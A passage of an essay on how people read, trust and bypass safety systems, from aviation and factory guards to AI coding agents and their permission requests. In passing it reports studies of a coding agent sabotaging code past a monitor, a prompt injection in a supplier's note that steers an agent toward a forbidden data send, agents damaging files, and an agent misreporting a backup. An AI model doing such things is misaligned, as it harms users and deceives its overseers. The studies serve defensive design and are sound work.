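Showing the TCAS instructions to the controller would have helped only if he had seen them almost immediately. The BFU doubted that he could have worked out a reliable instruction in the time left, even after noticing that both aircraft were descending. It recommended that TCAS instructions be sent to controllers automatically and that pilots be required to follow them whatever a controller says. Under such a rule, the crew would not have had to decide whether to trust TCAS or the controller.

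Software teams could face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an agent notices that it has damaged a database table and starts to undo its changes, while a colleague who sees only the damage restores last night's backup. Either repair might have worked alone, but together they could leave the table in a state nobody intended.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian report, traced the loss of control to MCAS, an automatic function meant to protect the aircraft from a stall by pushing its nose down. MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor that measured the angle at which the wings met the air.

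The pilots had not been told that MCAS existed. DW reported that they struggled for control as it kept pushing the nose down. Each time they corrected a push, the false reading that had caused it set off another.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms as a known fault, in which the tail's trim moves by itself, and would apply the existing procedure. The stall experiment suggests that this was optimistic. Pilots in the experiment left out steps they had practised the same day for a problem they already knew, whereas the Lion Air crew had to diagnose an unfamiliar one amid other warnings.

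The illegibility of MCAS made its malfunction harder to stop but did not cause it. At Überlingen both safety actions were reasonable in themselves, whereas MCAS was responding to a danger that didn't exist. Its action would have been wrong even with a perfect display of its purpose. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and training as well as the design of MCAS.

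The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely even though they didn't know about MCAS. But KNKT found that their entry in the defect record was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. The next crew therefore flew a dangerous aircraft without the best available clue to what was wrong with it.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. By then, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines how to respond. The crew did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the trim by hand, and they later switched the power back on. Explaining a safety function to people helps only if they can still override it.

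### Automated vehicles that brake or stop

On the road, safety actions mostly affect strangers. A driver following an automated car can't instruct it and may not see what it is braking for. If the car brakes where a human driver would have carried on, the driver behind, who assumed both cars would keep going, has very little time to revise that assumption.

Surprise at a safety system has caused crashes. In 2024, the US road safety regulator began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025.

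Rear-end collisions make up a large share of the crashes involving automated vehicles, but this share can be high even if automated vehicles are no more likely than human drivers to be in one. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 25 of them rear-end collisions. If an automated fleet also has 25 rear-end collisions over that distance but only 25 crashes of all other kinds, the rear-end share doubles to 50% although the risk of a rear-end collision is the same.

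Rates per mile are therefore more informative. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types, including front-to-rear collisions, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They included only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, so they can't rule out an increase in minor bumps. Their results are evidence against the idea that cautious braking cancels out the safety benefit.

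Vehicles that stop and stay stopped cause a different problem, which crash rates don't measure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and some Waymo vehicles stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed. The 7,000 figure doesn't give a failure rate without a count of the cars that got stuck.

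The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution. A car waiting for a reply would have looked much like a broken-down car to a driver behind it. The driver had no way to know whether to wait or go around.

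## Why people work around or switch off safeguards

People who keep losing time to the same unexplained stop look for a way to avoid it. Suppose a worker's sleeve keeps triggering the sensor that stops a robot arm, and the stops seem random to the worker. Each stop wastes half a minute and sometimes spoils a part. After a few weeks the worker decides that the sensor is faulty and starts pressing reset without looking round. Later, a colleague shows them how to bypass the sensor. The arm then runs all day and nobody gets hurt, which seems to confirm that the stops were pointless. Months later, a hand gets in the way and the arm doesn't stop, because the sensor is still bypassed.

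The worker won't easily correct this mistake through experience, because the wire also prevents the stops that might have shown them what the sensor was for. A developer who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them has adapted in much the same way.

Safety engineers use the terms "bypassing" and "defeating" for disabling a protective device or removing a guard. Automation researchers use the broader term "disuse" for disengaging an automated system.

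### Bypassed guards in factories

The most detailed evidence comes from metalworking. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) gave a short questionnaire to 940 people in Germany, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or company safety specialists. Inspectors also completed a longer questionnaire when they found a bypassed safeguard on a factory visit, which provided details of 202 machines.

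In *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the 940 respondents estimated on average that people had bypassed 37% of safeguards, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are experts' impressions, and the factory visits can't confirm them because inspectors recorded only machines with a bypassed safeguard.

The visits showed that bypassing a safeguard took people about 12 minutes on average, and that in about three-quarters of cases they didn't have to make or buy a special tool. Of those who bypassed a safeguard for a particular job, such as setting up the machine, 69% did not restore it for automatic operation.

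Inspectors rated the added danger at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators of the same machines rated it at 2.5. The researchers attribute the operators' lower rating to their having worked on the machines for a long time, usually without incident. This fits the end of the story about the wire, where each day without an accident makes the safeguard seem less necessary.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, which 839 people, mostly safety professionals, answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27% of machines had a bypassed safeguard and 10% had a permanently bypassed one. These estimates don't show that bypassing has declined since 2006, because the earlier figure counts safeguards and the later one counts machines across many industries. For wood and metalworking companies alone, the later estimate was 40% of machines. However,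 57% of respondents believed bypassing had become less common over the previous decade, and 19% believed it had become more common.

The problem also occurs outside Germany. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a survey of 300 Swiss companies, half of which had defeated protective devices.

Permanent bypassing is especially dangerous for co-workers who don't know about it. In the 2006 study, 5% of operators did not know that somebody had bypassed a safeguard on the machine they were using.

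### Misunderstood, or understood and in the way

Better legibility can reduce bypassing only if people bypass the safeguard because they misunderstand it, and much of the bypassing in these surveys has a different cause. For example, many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens a guard. An operator who opens the guard knows why the machine has stopped, but may still defeat the interlock because they need to watch the tool closely while they adjust it.

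When the 940 respondents gave reasons for bypassing in their own words, 43% of the answers concerned time, such as working faster or meeting production targets. Also, on roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where people had bypassed a safeguard for set-up or automatic operation, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working.

The later survey had similar results. Respondents most often associated bypassing with troubleshooting (63%), set-up (52%) and repair (51%), which usually require people to watch the machine's precise movements. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools, likewise lists setting up, test runs and clearing away metal shavings.

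The type of safeguard also matters. In the later German survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said this of protective devices such as light barriers. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance.

A clearer explanation of the stop would do little for any of these operators. They need a safe way to do the job, such as a mode that runs the tool slowly while they hold down a button. They may also need managers who don't tolerate bypassing. Where managers did tolerate it, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. In those workplaces, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by bypassing, compared with 18% elsewhere. These are only correlations, and managers may be more tolerant where machines are hard to use with their safeguards on.

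Misunderstanding probably plays a larger part when people consider a safeguard unreliable. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* describes an earlier review that found 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards and sorted them into ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour and corporate climate. Poor reliability was among the most frequent. But an operator who can't see what triggered a safeguard can't tell whether it is faulty or working properly. Some safeguards considered unreliable may therefore have been working properly but illegible to operators, and the German surveys did not distinguish between the two.

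Other operators understand how a guard works but don't believe there is a danger. Nearly a third of the operators in the 2006 study saw the safeguard as harassment and said the machine didn't need one. An explanation of why the machine stopped would probably change few minds unless it also showed them what could have happened.

The same distinction applies to the agent that stops before deleting database records. If the developer switches off its deletion check because they think it has a bug, a list of the records that don't match might change their mind. If they know those records are worthless test data, the list only confirms that the check is wasting their time. In that case, they need a way to exempt test data without disabling the check for everything else.

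### What unnecessary warnings do

People respond less to alarms that are often false. In a laboratory experiment that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, participants faced alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine.

If the danger is rare, even a good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one arm movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and a sensor catches every dangerous movement but also stops 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 movements, it will cause about 100 unnecessary stops and one necessary stop.

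Poor legibility makes a safeguard seem less accurate than it is. Suppose an arm stops 20 times a month and ten of the stops are necessary, but the worker can see the reason for only two. The safeguard is right half the time but seems to the worker to be right only a tenth of the time. Someone who behaved like most of Bliss's participants would take two of the 20 stops seriously instead of ten.

False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported on nearly 500 conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored genuine ones or responded to them more slowly. They often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger for themselves, which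 may protect them from the usual effect. A worker beside a halted robot arm often has no similar way to check whether the stop was necessary.

People's own judgement can also lead them to reject a useful warning. In research on landings at closely spaced parallel runways, 40% of approaches involved pilots not following a modified TCAS collision alert. The pilots seemed to judge the danger by different criteria from the system's. Aircraft came too close together more often when pilots did not comply.

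Drivers may be more likely to switch off safeguards that intervene often. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, checked the settings of nearly 1,000 cars at dealerships. Systems that warn of or prevent frontal crashes were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but systems that warn drivers or steer when they drift out of lane were on in only 51%. A lane system may react whenever a driver crosses a line without signalling, even on purpose, whereas automatic braking rarely acts. This may explain the difference, but the checks recorded only settings, so they can't confirm it. Drivers' resistance to a safeguard evidently isn't permanent, since a later round of checks, published in 2023, found lane systems on in nearly nine cars out of ten.

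### The Air Force's ground-collision system

The US Air Force had to overcome similar resistance among fighter pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so it can't protect them if they find it too annoying to leave on.

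*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Earlier systems had shown why the first two mattered. Those systems relied on warnings, which were prone to false alarms and couldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The results gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature and the last moment when the aircraft's strongest pull-up would still clear the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues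 give this budget as 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

Earlier efforts had defined nuisance warnings by height above the ground, which is a poor measure of urgency. An aircraft 300 metres up will hit the ground in two seconds if it is descending at 150 metres per second, but in 20 seconds if it is descending at 15. A height limit that suits a pilot in the faster descent would annoy a pilot in the slower one by triggering warnings too early.

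Pilots can also see the system preparing to act. Two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, move toward each other on the display in front of the pilot as the aircraft approaches a possible collision.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust or distrust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, which they had experienced in flight tests, and the chevrons, which helped them anticipate what it would do. They liked the recovery manoeuvre because it resembled the one they had learned in training. In the terms researchers use for robot motion, the chevrons made the action more legible, and the familiar manoeuvre made it more predictable.

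Pilots also told Koltai and colleagues that the system did not act sooner than they would have themselves. Some trusted it before flying with it because they respected the people who built it. Developers' good reputation can therefore lead people to trust a safeguard before they have seen how it behaves.

Test pilots are an unusual group, and these had worked on the system's development. The Air Force therefore planned a four-year study of operational pilots, described in Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the first year, F-16 pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree. They kept a healthy scepticism, attributed faults to hardware problems and knew that the system had saved lives. Activations did not harm the system's reputation,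 which the researchers had not expected. The *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

The interviews can't show how much each feature contributed, because pilots experienced them all together. Still, the test pilots' emphasis on false alarms suggests that avoiding unnecessary action matters more for a safeguard than announcing itself well. Acting late may also make the reason for it easier to see, since a pilot who is conscious and looking ahead will probably notice the ground.

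Robot designers can't simply copy the 1.5-second rule, because Auto-GCAS has a digital map of terrain that doesn't move, while a cobot has to allow for sudden movements by people. Many of the cobot's interventions will therefore turn out to be unnecessary. That gives workers more reason to doubt it and makes a visible explanation more important than in the cockpit.

### Does explaining a safeguard help people get round it?

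A person who knows what triggers a safeguard may also learn how to avoid triggering it. Research on Auto-GCAS gives this objection some support. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. The system's designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before. A later field study by Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons had the potential to change how pilots flew on operations. Using them to fly lower would be misuse, which means relying on automation for something other than its intended purpose. Misuse can happen even if nobody switches anything off.

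In factories, however, keeping people ignorant would do little to prevent bypassing, because they can already do it in minutes and some learn how from the manufacturer. In 19 of the 202 cases in the 2006 study, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to bypass the safeguard, and in ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code. In the later survey, 21% of respondents knew of a manufacturer's own employees bypassing safeguards.

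What the explanation contains also matters. A display that reads "Waiting for your arm to move away" doesn't help a worker disable the sensor. Exact thresholds are easier to exploit. If a developer knows that an agent asks for approval before deleting more than 1,000 records, they can tell it to delete 999 at a time. Where possible, a designer could give the reason for a particular stop without revealing the limit. But a robot that projects its protected zone onto the floor explains itself by showing the limit, and a worker can stand just outside it all day.

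Designers can also make bypassing visible. In the later German survey, 72% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, which include control systems that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. A software team could similarly have the system post a message in the shared channel whenever someone turns off an agent's deletion check. This wouldn't stop a determined developer, but colleagues would know that the check was off.

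## What a shared software workspace shows of an AI agent's safety actions

In a workspace of code, documents, tickets and chat, people learn about an agent mainly from what it has changed and what it writes. People at an assembly bench can at least see that a robot arm has stopped, but a software agent has no visible movement to watch. If someone switches off the agent's deletion check, colleagues can learn of it from a message in the team's channel, but only if they read it.

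An agent's actions are also fast and discrete. It can delete a table with one command, so a colleague can't see the action half done and guess what is coming. The text it produces along the way doesn't help much if nobody can read it fast enough. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about five.

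People who never gave an agent a task may see the effects of its actions hours later. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that filled a team's documents with comments about supposed contradictions, which were only differences between successive versions. The developers found out the next day, when notifications interrupted their work and many of them lost part of the morning.

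### Workspace awareness

Researchers faced a similar problem long before AI agents when they studied groupware, software that lets people work together at a distance. Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg used the term workspace awareness for knowing who else is in a shared workspace, what they are doing and what they have changed. The cues they named also include what each person seems to intend, which object they are working on and where they are looking.

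Around a real table, people pick up these cues by seeing each other's bodies, seeing objects move or change, and talking and pointing. Body movements give cues without any effort from the person observed, since someone who reaches for the scissors shows this without meaning to. But when an agent opens a file, people see nothing unless a designer has made the software display it.

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew on Gutwin's framework to give an agent a visible position. Their agent worked in the design program Figma, where a small character moved around the canvas as the agent drew each element. All ten professional designers who tried it said they could anticipate its next steps. One said they could see it creating a button and didn't need to read a paragraph. The study had no comparison version, and drawing is unusually easy to follow by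 eye.

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, did compare versions. Eighteen people wrote three small programs, each with a different form of the same coding assistant. One form acted almost only when asked. Another also offered help and edited code on its own initiative, but didn't show where it was working. The third did the same with its own moving cursor, a bubble that announced its intentions, and conversations attached to the relevant code. Participants then rated their experience from 1 to 7:

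| Version of the assistant | Felt disrupted | Felt aware of its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Acts almost only when asked | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Acts unasked, no visible presence | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Acts unasked, visible presence | 3.78 | 5.44 |

Ratings of disruption and awareness did not differ significantly between the two versions of the assistant that acted unasked, although Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible presence reduced disruption and improved awareness. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The third version also changed how conversations were organised, so any improvement might not be due to the cursor. Eight participants said the visible presence helped them follow the assistant, while a few people found it distracting.

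The first row may matter most for co-workers. People were most aware of the assistant's actions when they had asked for them, and a colleague who didn't set the task hasn't asked for any of the agent's actions.

### Six safety actions and their other readings

**Pausing.** A pause looks like a crash, a usage limit or a slow command. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent on real problems in code they had worked on before. One developer noticed that the agent's test run was taking a long time and realised that the tests were failing. The developer could tell this only because they knew how the tests normally behaved.

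**Limiting its scope.** Suppose an agent fixes a fault in the one file it was told to change and leaves the same fault in a neighbouring file. A colleague may think that the agent missed the second fault, or that the second file is fine. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for coding agents, and found strict orders to leave unrelated code alone. These files are stored with the code, so the colleague could look up the rule if they suspected there was one.

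**Working on a separate branch.** A branch is a parallel copy of the code, where changes affect nobody else until someone merges them. Developers who run several agents at once told Long and colleagues that they keep the agents' work separate to prevent conflicts. But a colleague who looks only at the main copy sees no activity, and may assume nobody has started the job and do it themselves. Even if they find the branch, they can't easily tell whether the work is unfinished or abandoned.

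**Undoing a change.** A reversal could mean that the agent found a fault, was told to go back, or mistook a colleague's work for an error. The last happened in Figma, where the first agent that Son and colleagues built couldn't tell its own edits from the designers' and sometimes reverted theirs. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while it worked. A reversal can also look like mere agreeableness. One of the Microsoft developers lost confidence in the agent because it would revert a change as soon as they said the change was wrong.

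When an agent backs up a customer table, a colleague finds a second table with a slightly different name. The colleague may not know whether it is a backup, a failed attempt or the new live version, and might delete it to tidy up. Deletion is more likely where agents already produce clutter. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied, for example, turned informal brainstorming into documents that, according to one team member, nobody ever opened.

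**Handing over.** When the agent puts someone's name on a ticket, it may be stuck, finished, or just keeping that person informed. The same agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, so a tag on a real emergency would have looked like all the others. Half-finished work can cause false alarms. One of the instruction files has the agent insert a placeholder number and ask the user to run a tool that replaces it. Until the user runs the tool, the placeholder looks like a mistake to anyone who opens the code.

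### A silent agent, with numbers

The observer models for robots can be applied to the first of these actions, here with assumed numbers. The database agent has gone silent, and before looking any further, the waiting colleague gives a crash a probability of 0.4, waiting for approval 0.3, a rate limit 0.2 and a refusal 0.1. Silence is equally likely under all four explanations, so by Bayes' rule these probabilities stay the same, and after an hour of silence a crash is still the colleague's best guess.

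Now suppose the agent can post a status line, "Waiting for approval to delete records". The third column gives the chance that the colleague would see this line under each explanation:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of seeing the line | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Waiting for approval | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.94 |
| Rate limit | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
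| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.191, gives the last column. One line of text raises the probability of "waiting for approval" from 0.30 to 0.94. The line can have this effect without appearing every time an agent waits for approval, as long as it is much rarer under the other explanations.

Once colleagues know that the agent posts such lines, the absence of one is also evidence. If no line appears, the probability that the agent has crashed rises from 0.40 to 0.49, and the probability that it is waiting for approval falls to 0.15. Colleagues will therefore be more likely to think an agent has crashed if it usually announces its pauses but misses one than if it has never announced any.

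A status line can also mislead when it is out of date. Suppose the "waiting for approval" line stays on the screen when an agent crashes while waiting, so that the chance of seeing it after a crash is 0.30 instead of 0.01. The colleague should then assign a probability of only 0.59 to the agent waiting for approval and 0.39 to a crash. A timestamp next to the line, updated every minute while the agent is running, would remove most of this ambiguity.

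### Developers at work beside an agent

The Microsoft developers mostly dealt with the lack of cues by watching the agent. After 84% of their requests, they followed its steps live instead of doing something else. One developer who worked on the code while the agent did found that it had duplicated part of the fix, and had to reject its changes. Another was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests nobody had requested, which deleted the log.

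Others avoided such collisions by not intervening. One developer saw the agent going wrong but let it finish, fearing that an interruption would break something. Kumar and colleagues also found that people stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions and 9% of shorter ones.

These observations come from a few people, most of them new to such tools, using an agent from early 2025. Today's agents make fewer mistakes, but a better agent can still duplicate work that a person is doing at the same time if neither can see what the other is doing. The developers in the study at least knew that an agent was running, while a colleague who doesn't know that has no reason to avoid starting the same work.

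More experienced users also watch their agents closely. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 professionals and surveyed 99 more, and found that the developers planned and supervised their agents' work carefully. Even so, one of those observed said "Well, that's not nice" when the agent unexpectedly modified a file he was editing.

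Agents are harder to monitor when a developer runs several at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who typically ran two to four agents at a time. They missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what. *Soei* (2026) points out that a developer who comes back to a running agent has to piece together its state from scrolling transcripts.

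Long and colleagues then built a planning tool with a dashboard that shows each agent's state and flags the ones that need attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the number of tasks completed in a given time by 63%, and people reported better awareness of what was happening. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, the tool improved observability but left directability about the same.

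Agents also need to be aware of people. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users changed the code themselves in 59% of the recorded coding-agent sessions they studied. They also interrupted nine models during repair tasks with small, plausible code edits that conflicted with the task. Each edit came with a message from a simulated user. Success rates fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, with a drop of less than two points for the two strongest models and 16.5 for the weakest. In 63% of the failed runs, the agent had kept the conflicting code.

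The edits were deliberately wrong, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary teamwork. It does show that an agent can read a changed file and still not work out what the change means for its task. If a colleague finishes the migration by hand because the agent is silent, the agent may resume with a plan that no longer fits the table.

### What developers want to see

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, had 20 students solve programming problems with an agent and with a simpler assistant that leaves more of the work to the person. The students solved 60% of the problems correctly with the agent and 25% with the assistant. But 55% said they understood the assistant's output better, a preference that fell just short of statistical significance. Participants wanted a quick way to find out what the agent had done and why. One had to ask the agent whether it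 had deleted most of the functions in a file.

In the instruction files that Dong and colleagues collected, engineers likewise told their agents to report actions and progress in plain technical language, without pleasantries, and to work in small steps that are easy to check and reverse. They also wanted agents to stop and ask when the stakes were high or the request was unclear. In a separate set of 15 interviews, experienced engineers said they expected agents to explain the reasoning behind their changes.

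People don't always read what they ask for. When the agent in the Microsoft study changed code, developers looked at the changed lines 67% of the time and at the agent's explanation only 31%. They ranked detailed explanations as the agent's least important feature. One developer missed a link they needed because it was buried in a long answer, and searched the web for it.

Developers may want reasons mainly when something surprises them, and otherwise prefer to check the work directly. That would reconcile the findings, although nobody has tested this. Safety actions would then be a special case, because when an agent holds back from deleting records, it leaves no changed lines to inspect, and a short explanation may be the only evidence a colleague gets.

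People may not act on a message even when it is prominent. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their code. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't given the alerts much thought.

### Several people and one agent

Almost everyone in these studies had given the agent its task. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) calls the literature on agents in group settings small but growing, and *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) notes that few researchers have tested conversational agents with teams of several people.

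One exception is *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* by Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025). They gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared text editor for a week. Anyone could create an agent or give it a task, and everyone could see the agents and their tasks. The agents could comment on the text but never edit it, a limit that all the writers could understand.

The teams treated each agent as belonging to whoever had made it. People used each other's agents, but creators made ten of the 11 changes to agents' profiles. On average, writers accepted an agent's reply to their own comment after about two minutes, and a reply to another person's comment after about an hour. A few very long gaps inflate the second figure, since some teams worked at different times of day. Still, if an agent posts a warning under one person's comment, other people may be slow to act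 on it.

Qadri and colleagues studied a more independent agent, one that could act without being asked. A large technology company had placed it in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, chosen to include both fans and critics.

The study wasn't about safety, but several of its findings bear on safety actions. The agent could respond to messages with emojis, which people use to show that they have seen a message or dealt with it. One participant said that the agent's reactions made this meaning less clear. If a colleague writes "Please don't touch the customer table" and the agent adds a thumbs-up, the colleague may not know whether it has stopped or only read the message.

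It was also unclear who could give the agent orders. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. So the colleague waiting for the database might be able to instruct the agent after all, without knowing whether the developer's instructions take priority.

Explaining a safety action to the whole team can conflict with privacy. The agent once posted a link to an unfinished poster that its author wasn't ready to show anyone. To protect confidences, its developers kept what people told it in one-to-one chats out of its group conversations. If an agent with this restriction stopped because of something the user had said in private, it couldn't tell the team why.

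The people interviewed had all agreed to have the agent on their team, so they knew more about it than an outsider would. Neither this study nor the one on shared documents tested whether co-workers could correctly identify a safety action.

### Which robot findings carry over

The basic reasoning of the observer models carries over well to software, because it needs only a list of possible explanations and some idea of how likely each is to produce what the colleague sees. The lesson about viewpoints also applies, and software has an advantage over a robot arm because it can give each person different information. For example, an agent can tell the colleague when the table will be free and send the developer the list of mismatched records.

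Exaggerated motion has no close equivalent in software, because an action such as a deletion happens too quickly for people to watch it unfold. An agent can instead announce a step before taking it, or choose an informative order for its steps, as in the earlier example of creating the new table first. The Figma agent came closest to a robot in this respect, because it drew slowly enough for people to watch.

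The assumption that people expect efficient action is harder to defend, because few people know what is easy for an agent. If a human colleague spends an afternoon on a backup, others can infer that the colleague is worried about something. An agent may make the same backup routinely in seconds, so people can infer much less about the risk from it.

Designers also shouldn't count on the benefit that distracted walkers got from a robot's movements in the hallway. If those walkers were responding to motion at the edge of their vision, a status line can't replace it, because someone has to read the line. A dashboard that people can take in at a glance may come closer. But colleagues in software usually have minutes or hours to respond, while a pilot or a worker at a robot arm has seconds. They can also check afterwards what happened, if someone kept a usable record.

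The last difference is that an arm's movement is part of the action, while a status line is only the agent's report of it and can be wrong. *Soei* proposes a monitoring system for coding agents that treats their reports as claims and stores the evidence separately. For the database agent that announced a backup but saved an empty file, this would mean showing the file's record count next to "backup complete".

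## Permission requests and check-ins

An agent uses a status line to show people what it is doing, and a permission request to ask someone to decide before it acts. In the database case, the agent stops before deleting the mismatched records and asks the developer whether to go ahead.

The program that runs the agent checks each proposed action against a set of rules. It allows harmless actions, such as reading a project file, and holds those the rules mark as risky. The developer sees a request and can approve the action, reject it or tell the agent to do something else. Many tools also let the developer approve all similar actions from then on.

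If a developer simply rejects an agent's request to delete some records, the agent may not be able to tell whether to leave only those records alone or to stop deleting altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

### What a request has to show

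To make an informed decision, the developer needs to know what the agent is about to do, what effect it will have, why it might be risky and whether anyone can undo it. A useful request might read, "Delete 214 old records that have no matching copy. There is no backup, so this is permanent."

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" More informative formats exist, such as diffs, which show which lines of a file would change, but products tend to use diffs for file edits and not for commands.

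*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the permission request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

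A permission request can describe an action accurately and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

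Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 32 |
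| The details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 43 |

In the last version, text above the buttons showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The software took this information from its own record of the agent's actions, because an agent that has been misled may describe them wrongly.

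People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they took about twice as long and found the work harder. The final reorganisation may have reduced unsafe approvals, but the effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the reorganisation.

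Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A developer who sees one dangerous request among hundreds will probably read less carefully. The study didn't test whether stating that an action is permanent improves decisions.

### How carefully developers say they read

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers on how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

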